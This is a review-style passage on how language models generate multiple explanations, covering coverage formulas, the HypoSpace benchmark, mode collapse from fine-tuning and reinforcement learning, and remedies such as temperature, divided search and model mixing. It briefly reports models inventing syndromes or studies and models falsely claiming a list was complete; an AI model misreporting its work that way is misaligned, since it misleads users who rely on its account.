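Written reasoning helped seven of the eight models on NeuLR and seven on ProofWriter, where a model has to chain premises. It helped none of them on UNcommonsense. Salimi and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps with chaining and often hurts open-ended generation. UniADILR fits this pattern less well, because five models did worse with written reasoning even though the task is formal and has a checkable answer.

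The gains are hard to interpret for two reasons. The Qwen models often failed to finish their written reasoning, and the scores count only completed answers, which may exaggerate these models' improvement. A model may also reason internally when the prompt asks for a direct answer, so the experiment compares two prompts rather than reasoning with no reasoning.

Longer reasoning tended to go with lower accuracy. On short problems, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 78.5% of the time when it wrote two steps and 53.1% when it wrote eight. Harder problems may produce longer reasoning, so this does not show that shortening the reasoning would improve accuracy.

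For someone who wants many explanations, a model's reasoning matters as much as its answer, because it may contain valid explanations that the model later dropped. In three of the larger models, the reasoning contained meaningfully different hypotheses in 70% of the failures and 59% of the successes. This variety looks like wandering on a benchmark with one correct answer, but it could be useful to a person who needs the full set of explanations.

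### Lists, retrieval and teams of agents

To get several explanations from a language model, a user can ask for the whole list at once, or feed each answer back and ask for another, as in GEAR's experiment. Tafjord and colleagues compared the two approaches on a related task, listing everything that follows from a set of facts and rules. When the problems resembled the training data, the model's list was exactly right 95.5% of the time if it wrote everything at once and 99.0% if it added one conclusion at a time. When the problems needed longer chains of reasoning, the figures fell to 48.9% and 94.8%.

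Feeding earlier outputs back to the model may help less with explanations than with deduction. In a deduction, each conclusion can serve as a premise for the next, so feeding it back shortens the remaining work. Listing "the router is off" doesn't help the model generate "the address record is wrong", although it may discourage the model from repeating the first explanation.

Retrieval means searching an outside source and adding the results to the prompt, to fill gaps in the model's knowledge and discourage invented facts. *Graph of States* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes diagnostic systems that look up medical literature or an organisation's standard procedures. Its own experiments concern retrieving evidence about a particular case, such as a scan or a server log, and allowing more retrievals generally improved the diagnosis. But retrieval does not necessarily widen the set of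 explanations. A search for evidence of a heart attack will mostly return material about heart attacks, so the reasoner still has to think of the alternatives.

Teams of agents divide the work among several copies of a model, each with different instructions. One copy may propose explanations while others criticise them, or each may act as a specialist. The aim is to bring in more information and catch mistakes that a single line of reasoning would miss.

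Luo and colleagues compared single GPT-5.1 agents with teams of GPT-5.1 agents on 138 medical cases from journals and 150 computer system failures at Lenovo. Each agent or team began with the symptoms or the alert and had to request further evidence. The researchers organised the reasoning as a single chain, a tree of alternatives, a graph whose branches can merge, or a forest of several trees.

In medicine, teams found the exact diagnosis between 0 and 1.5 percentage points more often than single agents, at more than twice the cost. On the computer failures, teams did between 0.7 points worse and 7.3 points better. Teams could also gather more evidence, since each specialist could make three retrievals, while a single agent could make only five in total. The small gains may therefore come from the extra evidence rather than the division of labour. The experiment does not isolate the effect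 of criticism between agents.

### Searching with a graph of hypotheses

Luo and colleagues found four recurring failures in these systems. The models invented evidence for a favoured hypothesis, lost track of what they had ruled out, kept a hypothesis after evidence counted against it, and stopped at a superficial cause. The researchers attribute these failures to the way the systems mix hypotheses and facts in a long text, with no rule for when to go deeper or backtrack.

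Their system, Graph of States, stores this information in a graph. The nodes are symptoms, pieces of evidence and hypotheses, and the links record which evidence supports or refutes which hypothesis. The search proceeds as follows:

1. A central agent reads the symptoms and proposes some broad hypotheses, each with a confidence score.
2. The system selects the hypothesis with the highest score, and specialist agents look for evidence about it.
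3. The central agent adds the evidence to the graph and adjusts the scores.
4. If the leading hypothesis is far enough ahead of the next one and has enough supporting evidence, the central agent proposes more specific versions of it. If it is already specific enough to answer the question, the search ends.
5. If a rival overtakes a broad hypothesis on which the current one depends, the system goes back to that level and discards everything more specific.

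In one of the Lenovo cases, several alerts came from the same machine. The system first focused on the hypothesis that the machine's file system had become read-only. A specialist agent confirmed this and found messages about corrupted file-system records. The system then reported this corruption as the underlying cause.

Graph of States found the exact diagnosis in 31.9% of the medical cases, compared with 23.2% for the best of the eight other systems. For the computer failures, the figures were 70.7% and 34.0%. When answers that were only related to the true cause also counted, the gap in the computer failures nearly disappeared, at 88.0% against 86.7%. The other systems usually found the right area, but Graph of States was better at finding the specific cause. It cost $0.12 per medical case, compared with $0.73 for the most accurate of the other systems on those cases.

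Luo and colleagues then removed parts of the system and repeated the medical test. Removing either the graph or the rules for moving between levels reduced accuracy to 12.3%. Replacing the graph with organised written notes gave 18.1%. All three results were below the 21.0% that a single agent achieved with an ordinary chain of reasoning. The parts evidently depend on one another, so the test does not show how much a graph would add to a simpler system.

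This search is designed to find one cause, so it is a poor way to list all of them. It concentrates on the leading hypothesis and stops once that is specific and well supported, so it may never investigate the rivals. The graph keeps the rival broad hypotheses, and a user could find them there at the end. To produce a fuller list, the system would have to develop each of them into specific explanations instead of returning to them only when the leading hypothesis fails.

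### Do language models perform abduction?

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that language models only appear to perform abduction. A model learns which words tend to follow which. Because people write down many explanations, it learns what explanations look like and which causes usually go with which effects. A person who sees smoke infers a real fire, whereas a model produces the word "fire" because texts often link smoke and fire. On this view, the model neither understands nor tests whether its explanation is true.

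Floridi and colleagues accept that models seem to generate plausible hypotheses, which they call weak abduction, and even to select the best one when someone supplies the options (strong abduction). But they also describe "over-abduction", in which a model tends to give an explanation where a person might say that there is not enough information. The explanation sometimes includes an invented syndrome or study. A request for ten explanations may therefore produce ten even if only four fit.

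They consider the objection that models sometimes match or beat people on reasoning tests. They reply that the models may have seen many similar problems in training and often fail when a problem changes slightly. The failures they cite come from models of 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current ones. The reply also makes the thesis hard to test, because no result could count in the models' favour if a correct answer shows only good imitation and a wrong one shows a lack of reasoning. The fact that a model samples its words does not rule out reasoning either, since the probabilities could come from a process that weighs causes against evidence.

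Another response is that people can use the output without first settling the dispute. Peirce's test for admitting a hypothesis sets no condition on its origin, and a mechanic can check a battery without asking who suggested it. Floridi and colleagues partly agree. They write that a difference in process may not affect the content of a hypothesis, but does affect whether anyone is justified in believing it. They recommend using models to suggest hypotheses that people then evaluate, and cite a 2023 study of a criminal investigation in which some of the suggestions were new and worth exploring.

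A person or a program can check the validity of each explanation separately, but neither can judge coverage from the output alone. A list of five good explanations looks the same whether there are five in total or fifty, so a claim that the list is complete has to be based on how the model produced it.

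## Why repeated sampling misses valid explanations

The simplest way to get more explanations from a language model is to ask the same question many times and pool the answers. This finds more valid explanations when the model spreads its probability more evenly over them. If a few explanations have most of the probability, nearly every new answer is a repeat.

### Expected coverage

Suppose that m explanations fit the observations and that each draw returns explanation i with probability pᵢ. Suppose also that the draws are independent, as they are when a user starts a new session for each question. One draw misses explanation i with probability 1 − pᵢ, so N draws all miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ. Otherwise they find it at least once. Averaging the chance of finding each explanation gives the expected coverage:

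expected coverage = (1/m) × Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ]

With 100 equally likely explanations, each pᵢ is 0.01. A hundred draws miss any given explanation with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so they find about 63 of the 100 on average. Finding all 100 takes about 519 draws on average. When k explanations are still missing, the next draw finds a new one with probability k/100, so the average wait is 100/k draws. The waits for k = 100 down to 1 add up to about 519 draws, and the last five explanations account for about 228 of them.

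No other distribution over the 100 explanations gives a higher expected coverage for the same number of draws. If five of them together have 99% of the probability, an average of only one draw in 100 returns one of the other 95. Each draw can add at most one explanation, so 100 draws find at most 5 + 1 = 6 explanations on average, however the remaining 1% is divided. The table gives the expected number found if the 99% is split equally among the five and the 1% equally among the 95.

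| Draws | All 100 equally likely | Five carry 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 6 |
| 500 | 99 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 67 |

In the uneven case, finding all 100 would take about 49,000 draws on average.

Invalid answers also use up draws. If half the draws are invalid and the rest fall evenly on the 100 explanations, 100 draws find about 39. An explanation with probability zero will never appear, however many draws the user makes. This can happen in practice because many systems discard the least likely next words at each step of writing. If the browser extension that blocks the web page can be reached only through a discarded word, new sessions will never produce it.

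### Problems with a known number of answers

*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage exactly. Its artificial problems, drawn from three domains, are small enough for a program to list the whole admissible set, meaning every explanation that fits the observations within a fixed vocabulary.

In the causal domain, a model is given what changes when someone disturbs one part of a system, and has to propose a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which parts affect which. Suppose that disturbing A changes both B and C. Five graphs fit. A may affect both B and C directly, with no arrow between B and C or an arrow in either direction (three graphs), or it may affect one of them only through the other (two graphs). If disturbing B also changes C, two graphs remain. In both, A affects B and B affects C, and they differ only in whether A also affects C directly.

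In the spatial domain, the model is given a top view of a grid that shows which squares hold blocks, and has to propose a structure in which no block floats. If three squares are occupied and each stack can be up to three blocks high, 3³ = 27 structures fit the view. In the genetic domain, the model is told whether offspring show a trait, given whether each parent does, and has to propose a Boolean formula that links the parents' traits to the offspring's, such as "mother and not father".

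Chen and colleagues score each run on validity (the share of proposals that fit the observations), uniqueness (the share that do not repeat an earlier proposal, whether or not they fit) and coverage (the share of all valid explanations that the run finds). In most experiments, the model makes exactly as many proposals as there are valid explanations, so a perfect run scores 100% on all three and coverage cannot exceed validity or uniqueness.

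A model can propose mostly unique explanations and still miss most of the valid ones. On the easiest causal problems, 83% of Llama-3.3-70B's proposals were unique, but only 30% were valid, and its coverage was 24%.

### What seven models covered

The table shows average coverage at the hardest of the three original difficulty levels in each domain.

| Model | Causal graphs | Block structures | Boolean formulas |
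|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99% | 99% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 95% | 47% |
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 85% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51% | 49% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 14% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2% | 6% | 11% |

Because the best models had found nearly all the valid explanations in the first two domains, Chen and colleagues gave three of them larger problems, with 160 valid graphs and 125 valid block structures. Validity stayed at 100% for all three. On the graphs, coverage fell to 72% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 71% for GPT-5 and 58% for Grok 4. On the blocks, it fell to 65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 75% for GPT-5 and 79% for Grok 4. All 160 of GPT-5's graphs fitted the data, but about 46 repeated earlier ones, so it missed about 46 valid graphs. Chen and colleagues attribute the repeats to mode collapse, a model's tendency to return the same few outputs when many are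 valid.

Repetition explains less of the shortfall on the hardest Boolean problems. Only 65% of GPT-5's proposals there were valid, so its coverage could not have passed 65% even without repeats. The stronger models lost coverage through broken rules, invalid formulas and duplicates. GPT-4o's proposals were valid slightly more often, at 68%, but its coverage was only 14% because it kept repeating the same formulas. Changing the sampling settings or tripling the number of proposals did not reliably raise coverage on this task.

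The version of *HypoSpace* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning also includes a case with real data on six yeast genes that help move material around the cell. Biologists had disabled each gene on its own and seven of the possible pairs. Chen and colleagues reduced each result to "survives" or "dies" and listed every Boolean hypothesis that fitted the results. The list shrank as they added results for pairs, and one pair shortened it far more than the others. The yeast survives the loss of either gene in that pair but dies if it loses both.

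GPT-5 and Grok 4 found every hypothesis that fitted all the results. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed only valid hypotheses and covered 85.7% of the valid set. Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B found no valid hypotheses, although most of their proposals were unique. All the scores are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that there were only seven hypotheses to find. The paper's introduction, however, mentions more than 100. If there were only seven, full coverage is weak evidence that a model could cover a larger set.

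### Repeats with the list in view

Chen and colleagues describe the proposals as independent samples, and conclude from a theoretical analysis that a model with sharply uneven probabilities must have poor coverage at any realistic number of draws. But in their task they also show the model its earlier proposals, so the draws are not independent and the coverage formula does not apply to them directly.

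The scores show that the models used the history to avoid repeats. If all explanations were equally likely, an independent sampler that made as many draws as there were explanations would cover about 63% of either of the larger sets. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered more than that on the graphs, and all three models did on the blocks. On the smaller sets, the best models averaged more than 99% coverage, which independent draws could not produce.

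The formula explains why repeatedly asking the same question in new sessions will miss explanations. It does not explain why GPT-5 repeated about 46 graphs it had already proposed, because a model that can see its earlier answers could reach full coverage, even if it strongly favours some graphs, by proposing the most probable graph not yet listed each time. Comparing a new graph with more than a hundred old ones may become harder as the history grows. The model may also be unable to generate the remaining graphs. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

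### Forty formulas, eight functions

In the Boolean domain, the scores depend heavily on which formulas count as duplicates. HypoSpace compares formulas in a standard form that ignores only the order of terms, repeated terms and unnecessary brackets. It therefore counts "not (x and y)" and "(not x) or (not y)" as two explanations, although they give the same result for every input.

Two yes-or-no inputs have four combinations, so only 2⁴ = 16 functions from inputs to output are possible. A single observation fixes the output for one combination, which leaves eight functions. But Chen and colleagues describe a problem with one observation and 40 admissible formulas, an average of five per function. GPT-4o found 9 of the 40, which could include all eight functions or only two or three.

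Counting equivalent formulas separately can make sense, since two chains of genes may produce the same outcome in different ways. But the 48% on the hardest problems measures coverage of formulas, and coverage of functions could be quite different.

The same problem affects the clearest evidence of a preference for simple explanations. On the hardest Boolean problems, at least 96% of each model's valid proposals had three operators or fewer. No model found any of the formulas with four or five, though GPT-5 found 68% of the simpler ones. But "and", "or" and "not" can express 14 of the 16 functions with at most two operators, and only "one or the other but not both" and its negation need four. A model that skips the other long formulas therefore misses only longer ways of writing functions that shorter formulas can express.

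The causal graphs are better evidence, because adding an arrow changes the claim about what causes what. At the hardest original level, Claude Opus 4 found 71% of the valid graphs with up to three arrows but only 36% of those with more. DeepSeek-R1 found 96% and 66%. The gap was at most two percentage points for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, which found nearly all the valid graphs. When a model is biased toward simpler explanations, pooling its answers will tend to leave out the more complicated ones, including any that are true.

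For the problem with 40 formulas, Chen and colleagues also asked three models to explain how they were searching. All three began with simple formulas and moved on to longer ones. GPT-4o stopped after 9 and wrote that it had covered everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped at 23 and Grok 4 at 22, and they wrote, in effect, that the list was long enough or the possibilities were endless. This was only one problem, and the researchers classified the explanations by searching for key phrases. Still, it is a good reason for users not to rely on a model's claim that its list is complete.

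### Newer models and independent draws

HypoSpace tested models from 2024 and 2025. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai et al., October 2026) tested newer ones. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training that rewards answers a program can check. One of the paper's tasks is to complete a partly coloured graph so that no two linked points have the same colour. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 128 of these problems eight times each, with no memory of earlier attempts.

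All 1,024 answers were correct, but each set of eight contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. Two answers to the same problem matched 95.1% of the time, compared with about 19% if every valid colouring had been equally likely. Eight draws from five equally likely colourings would find about 4.2 of them on average. A model that gave one colouring 97.5% of the time and a second one otherwise would come close to the measured figures, with 95.1% of pairs matching and 1.18 colourings per eight draws.

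The colourings are solutions that don't explain anything. The prompt also asked for exactly one answer, so a model that gave the same correct colouring every time was following its instructions. HypoSpace is closer to listing explanations, because its models had access to their earlier proposals. But the colouring test meets the formula's condition that draws are independent, and it shows how uneven a model's probabilities can be even when every answer is right.

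Sampling more answers helped only a little. D'Aliberti and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for 512 answers to each of 480 problems, 32 for each combination of five tasks and three difficulty levels. On the hardest colouring problems, the 512 answers contained an average of 1.72 different colourings. A programming task required a short function that returns a divisor of each number in a list. Its hardest problems each had about 355 valid combinations of divisors, and 512 answers produced an average of 1.34 of them. Results were better in a meal-planning task with about 16 or 17 known solutions per problem, where 512 answers produced between five and seven different choices of ingredients. At that point, doubling the number of answers was still adding 0.6 to 0.7 of a solution.

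D'Aliberti and colleagues found the same narrowness in models from several developers. They tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on four of the tasks. At the third difficulty level, each model solved at least 99.4% of the problems within eight attempts, but the eight attempts produced only 1.35 to 1.79 different solutions on average.

### How training narrows a model's output

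A language model first learns to predict text, which produces a base model. Its developers then usually post-train it, which can include fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the variety of outputs through these stages in Olmo 3, an open model family with a published version for each stage. They generated 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

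Even the base model was fairly repetitive, with 16 answers about as varied as 3.4 entirely dissimilar ones. The figure for the fully trained models was about 1.8. The table shows where the variety was lost, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
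| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same types of training but lost their variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues link this to the training data, since Think learned from reasoning written by only two other models, while Instruct's examples came from more sources. However, Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model, which had already lost variety, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. Telling Think to answer without reasoning first did not restore the variety, which suggests that the loss comes from what the model learned rather than from the format of its answers.

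Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it doesn't harm the user. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the decline remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on one set of programming problems. The figure of 93% for reinforcement learning alone needs the same caution, because part of those models' variety consisted of wrong answers. On school mathematics problems, they were right on 49% to 61% of first attempts, compared with 93% for Think.

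Fine-tuning can lead a model to try fewer alternatives when the training data shows only one of several reasonable ways to proceed and gives no reason for the choice. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, call such places "forks in the road". They trained small models to trace a path through a graph in which the first step offered two branches and nothing nearby showed which was right. As training continued, the models succeeded more often on the first try. But the chance that at least one of many tries would succeed rose and then fell, because the models had become confident in one branch even when it was wrong. When the training examples traced the path backwards from its end, which removed the fork, this chance stayed close to 100%. They call this chance "coverage", but it differs from the share of explanations found.

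In another experiment, half of the worked solutions to a set of mathematics problems were in prose and half in code. Success over many tries again fell sharply in later training when each problem came with only one kind of solution, but fell only slightly when each came with both, even though the overall mixture was the same. For explanations, this suggests that a thousand observations with one explanation each would be worse training material than fewer observations with several each, although these studies did not test that.

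Fine-tuning can increase a model's variety as well as reduce it. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two answers to the same question match, both for models and for people. On three large opinion surveys, answers from three of the four models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's. After fine-tuning on enough survey responses, all four models came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than human programmers, and fine-tuning reduced their variety. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the model's matching rate and the human rate is at most √KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from those of the population it is learning from. A model that has learned that population well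 must therefore have about as much variety as the population does.

This fits the fork experiments if fine-tuning mainly reproduces the variety in its data. But matching human variety would not guarantee good coverage of explanations, because people also think of some causes much more often than others.

Reinforcement learning can narrow the range of answers a model gives, even when it rewards all correct answers equally. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses a simplified learner with a separate adjustable score for each answer, where a higher score gives a higher probability. Training to maximise the average reward changes the score of answer i at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where pᵢ is the answer's probability, rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the current average reward. The rate includes pᵢ because the learner trains on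 each answer only as often as it produces it.

Suppose two correct explanations have probabilities of 30% and 20%, and a single wrong answer has the other 50%. Correct answers earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.5. The two correct scores rise at rates of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. After one step of size 1, the probabilities are about 36% and 23%. Both explanations have become more likely and the wrong answer less likely, but the ratio between the two explanations has grown from 1.50 to 1.58. The more common explanation is now sampled even more often, and the ratio keeps growing.

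Sinha and colleagues call the eventual collapse inevitable, and d'Aliberti and colleagues likewise conclude that, in this idealised setting, a correct answer that starts ahead of the others ends up with all the probability. But the collapse slows as wrong answers disappear, because r̄ approaches 1 and the scores almost stop changing. Real training may also include a penalty for moving away from the original model, which counteracts the collapse. The reward itself does not favour a narrow model, since a model that spread its answers evenly over all the correct ones would receive the same reward.

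D'Aliberti and colleagues found the predicted narrowing when they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on five tasks with three reinforcement learning methods. The model's correct answers became less varied in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and method. On the divisor task, it solved 73 of 128 problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterwards, depending on the method.

This looks inconsistent with the 93% that Karouzos and colleagues measured for Olmo 3 after reinforcement learning alone. They compared the meaning of all answers, including wrong ones, while d'Aliberti and colleagues counted only distinct correct solutions. The models, tasks and amounts of training also differed, so the two results do not settle how much narrowing reinforcement learning usually causes.

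Once an explanation has become rare, this kind of training is unlikely to bring it back. An explanation with probability p appears at least once in a group of G practice answers with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ, as in the coverage formula. With 16 answers per group, as in d'Aliberti and colleagues' experiments, an explanation with a probability of 0.1% appears in only 1.6% of groups. The other groups contain no correct example of it to reward.

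## Ways to make a model search more widely

The easiest remedies for missed explanations are to change the settings, the prompt or the mix of models, without modifying the models themselves. The right remedy depends on what is going wrong, which a user can find out without knowing every explanation. Chen and colleagues recommend stricter instructions or an outside checker if many proposals are invalid, and rejecting repeats or dividing up the search if most are valid but repeat each other.

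### More answers and a higher temperature

A model's temperature controls how evenly it spreads its choices over the possible next words. If the odds between two words are r to 1 at temperature 1, they are r^(1/T) to 1 at temperature T. Suppose two explanations begin with different words, and at temperature 1 the model starts the first 97.5% of the time and the second 2.5%, odds of 39 to 1. Eight independent answers then have an 18% chance of including the second explanation. At temperature 2, the odds drop to about 6 to 1 and the chance rises to 70%. But a higher temperature evens out the odds at every point in the answer, including those where only one word is correct.

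Chen and colleagues tried both remedies on HypoSpace's hardest Boolean problems. The table shows coverage at three temperatures and how coverage changed when a model made three times as many proposals as there were valid formulas.

| Model | T = 0.2 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | Three times the proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.6% | 14.0% | 10.5% | −1.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23.0% | 17.1% | 24.9% | +1.8 points |
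| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.0% | 49.9% | 50.3% | −9.9 points |

Neither remedy helped reliably. The temperature results have standard deviations of 6 to 15 points, so most of the differences could be noise. The larger budget can't itself have caused Gemini's loss of 9.9 points, because a run keeps everything it has found as it continues. The loss must come from differences between the runs, so a gain of 1.8 points is very weak evidence that a larger budget helps.

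D'Aliberti and colleagues tested newer models on problems with many correct solutions. With GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning switched off, raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the average number of different correct solutions in eight answers from 0.67 to 1.15, but the share of correct answers fell from 62% to 56%. Switching reasoning on increased the average more, to 1.62 on the same problems. For Grok 4.3, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 made no clear difference. For Kimi K3, the same change cut accuracy from 97% to 21% and halved the number of different solutions, because 696 of its 960 answers hit the length limit. When raising the temperature, it therefore helps to watch for unfinished and invalid answers, and to lower it again if they increase faster than new explanations appear.

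### Asking for new answers

Showing a model its earlier answers reduces repeats but does not eliminate them. GPT-5, for example, still repeated causal graphs in HypoSpace. A program can also compare each reply with the earlier answers and ask again if it is a repeat. This becomes less effective as repeats make up a growing share of the replies.

Asking a model for more variety can reduce coverage. *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) describes a system that turns hypotheses about a fact into searches for the matching entry in a taxonomy. In a pilot, an explicit instruction to be diverse made the hypotheses overlap less, but together they also covered less. Each hypothesis became worse at finding the right entry, with recall in the first 200 results falling by 3 to 8 percentage points. The researchers went back to sampling without the instruction and left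 the selection to a later step.

In verbalized sampling, the user asks a model for several answers at once, for example five, with a probability for each, and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer familiar text, so a model trained on their ratings learns to give its most typical answer when asked for only one. Asking for a whole distribution of answers makes the model more likely to include less typical ones.

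The technique does make single answers more varied. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested it on story writing with two small models and two sets of prompts. Compared with ordinary sampling, it raised scores for variety by 11 to 15 points out of 100 on their measure, and scores for quality, as judged by other language models, by 1 to 7 points.

The probabilities seem to add little for someone who wants the whole list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers, using questions that have many answers. When the models could give up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.4% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 92.8% with GPT-4o. The original verbalized sampling prompt covered 89.3% with the Llama model and 77.6% with GPT-4o. The random draw doesn't help a user collecting explanations either, since it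 discards all but one item on the list. The model generates the stated probabilities as text, and they may not match how often it would give each answer or how likely each answer is to be true.

### Dividing the search

A user can ask for explanations of a specific kind instead of just asking for different ones. For the web page that won't load, the user could ask separately for causes in the laptop, the home network, the internet provider and the site's server. Each request directs the model to an area it might otherwise neglect.

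Chen and colleagues divided the search by complexity. On a Boolean task, their program asked for valid formulas with exactly zero operators, then exactly one, and so on, while telling the model to avoid its earlier proposals. All the percentages they report correspond to whole numbers out of 78 formulas, 49 with up to three operators and 29 with more, which suggests that the comparison used a single problem. In those terms, the models found the following numbers of formulas:

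| Model | Usual method | Divided by complexity | Of these, more than three operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30 | 24 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 22 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 26 | 29 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Coverage rose for four models and fell for three, and the average fell from 17.7 formulas to 16.4. GPT-5 and Gemini found fewer simple formulas because the method used part of the budget on complex ones, which they mostly failed to find. The clearest success was Grok 4, which found five longer formulas when no model had found any with the usual method. That count may overstate the benefit, because longer formulas often only restate shorter ones.

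Chen and colleagues also used the answer key to allocate requests in proportion to the number of valid formulas at each level. A user would not have this key, but could give each level the same number of requests at first, then move the rest to the levels that still produce new explanations. A level that returns only invalid answers or repeats may be empty, or the model may be unable to search it. Dividing explanations by type can also miss a cause that fits none of the categories. For example, the site might have blocked the household's internet address, which is neither a fault in the home network nor a server failure. A final request for causes outside the categories would give the model a chance to name it.

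### Combining different models

Sampling from two models that favor different explanations can produce a wider range than taking the same number of answers from one. Suppose one model gives explanation X 95% of the time and Y 5%, and the other does the reverse. Eight answers from either model include 1.34 distinct explanations on average, while four from each almost always include both.

D'Aliberti and colleagues gave 1,920 problems to seven models and compared eight answers from one model with four answers from each of two. All 21 pairs found more distinct solutions than their two members did on average, by 0.12 to 0.27 solutions per problem. However, only ten pairs did better than both members. For the other eleven, a user who knew which model was better could have done at least as well by using it alone. Choosing that model in advance is difficult if the best model varies from question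 to question, and *No Single Best Model for Diversity* proposes training a router, a program that chooses the model.

Mixing models does not help with explanations that they all neglect. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected 1.1 million poems from 16 models and found that models have some habits of their own and share others. The word "plea" appeared in 26% to 53% of the poems by Google's Gemma 3 models, depending on size, and in no more than 2% of those by any other model. But every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. If models also favour the same causes when they generate explanations, a second model may add almost nothing to a short list because it has the same gaps as the first, so their agreement is weak evidence that the list is complete.

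### Changing how each attempt begins

Another approach is to choose the first step of each attempt in advance and let the model complete the rest. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (Burton, 2026) tested this on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The main model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, tried to prove 244 theorems. With ordinary sampling, it proved 38 within 16 attempts per theorem and 42 within 32. Another 32 attempts per theorem added none.

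Burton then used a fixed schedule of common opening moves, such as "simplify the goal", and short hints. The model proved 55 theorems within 16 attempts and 60 within 64. Over three repetitions of the 16-attempt comparison, the average gain was about 12 theorems. To test whether any change to the prompt would help, Burton also reworded the instructions, which left the total at 38, and added irrelevant comments, which cut it to 25. With hints but no fixed openings, the model proved 48. The gains evidently came from suggesting a different proof strategy rather than from changing the wording.

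Most of the gain was on theorems that other provers usually proved without the openings, so the openings mainly recovered proofs that the model had been missing. They did not help every prover. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved about as many theorems as before, though these included three that no prover had proved by ordinary sampling. Goedel-Prover, which learned from example proofs without reinforcement learning, proved about 10 fewer. A user should therefore compare a schedule of openings with the same number of ordinary attempts before relying on it.

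Proof search is only an analogy for listing explanations, because each theorem needs only one proof and Burton did not count different proofs of the same theorem. For the dead web page, the equivalent would be to start one answer with "The laptop is looking in the wrong place because", another with "Something is blocking the request because", and so on.

### Training a model for variety

Training takes far more compute than prompting and needs access to the model, but it can change which explanations the model tends to give. He and colleagues turned GEAR's scores into training data by comparing pairs of candidates for the same problem. They preferred candidates in the required format, then candidates that fitted the observations. If both fitted, they preferred the one with the higher average of generalizability and added diversity. This gave 839,522 pairs without any reference answers. They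 trained three small models to make the preferred candidates more likely, with more weight on whichever kind of preference a model was learning fastest.

The table compares the models before and after training, with three candidates for each new problem. The last column gives γ, GEAR's count of different predictions per input.

| Model | Correct format | Consistent | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% → 97% | 0.2% → 2.0% | 1.00 → 1.18 |
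| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% → 100% | 3.7% → 4.1% | 1.00 → 1.05 |
| NextCoder-7B | 86% → 99% | 1.3% → 3.0% | 1.08 → 1.15 |

Llama's consistency rose tenfold, but 98% of its candidates still failed. Much of the improvement was in following the format. The gains in variety were also small relative to the maximum γ of 3 for three candidates.

Other methods change the reward in reinforcement learning. Sinha and colleagues have the model generate a group of practice answers, then divide the reward for each correct answer by the fraction of the group that gave that answer, so a rare correct answer gets a larger reward than a common one. With this change, the score of answer i in their simplified learner changes at the rate rᵢ − pᵢR, where rᵢ is the answer's reward, pᵢ is its probability and R is the sum of the rewards of all possible answers.

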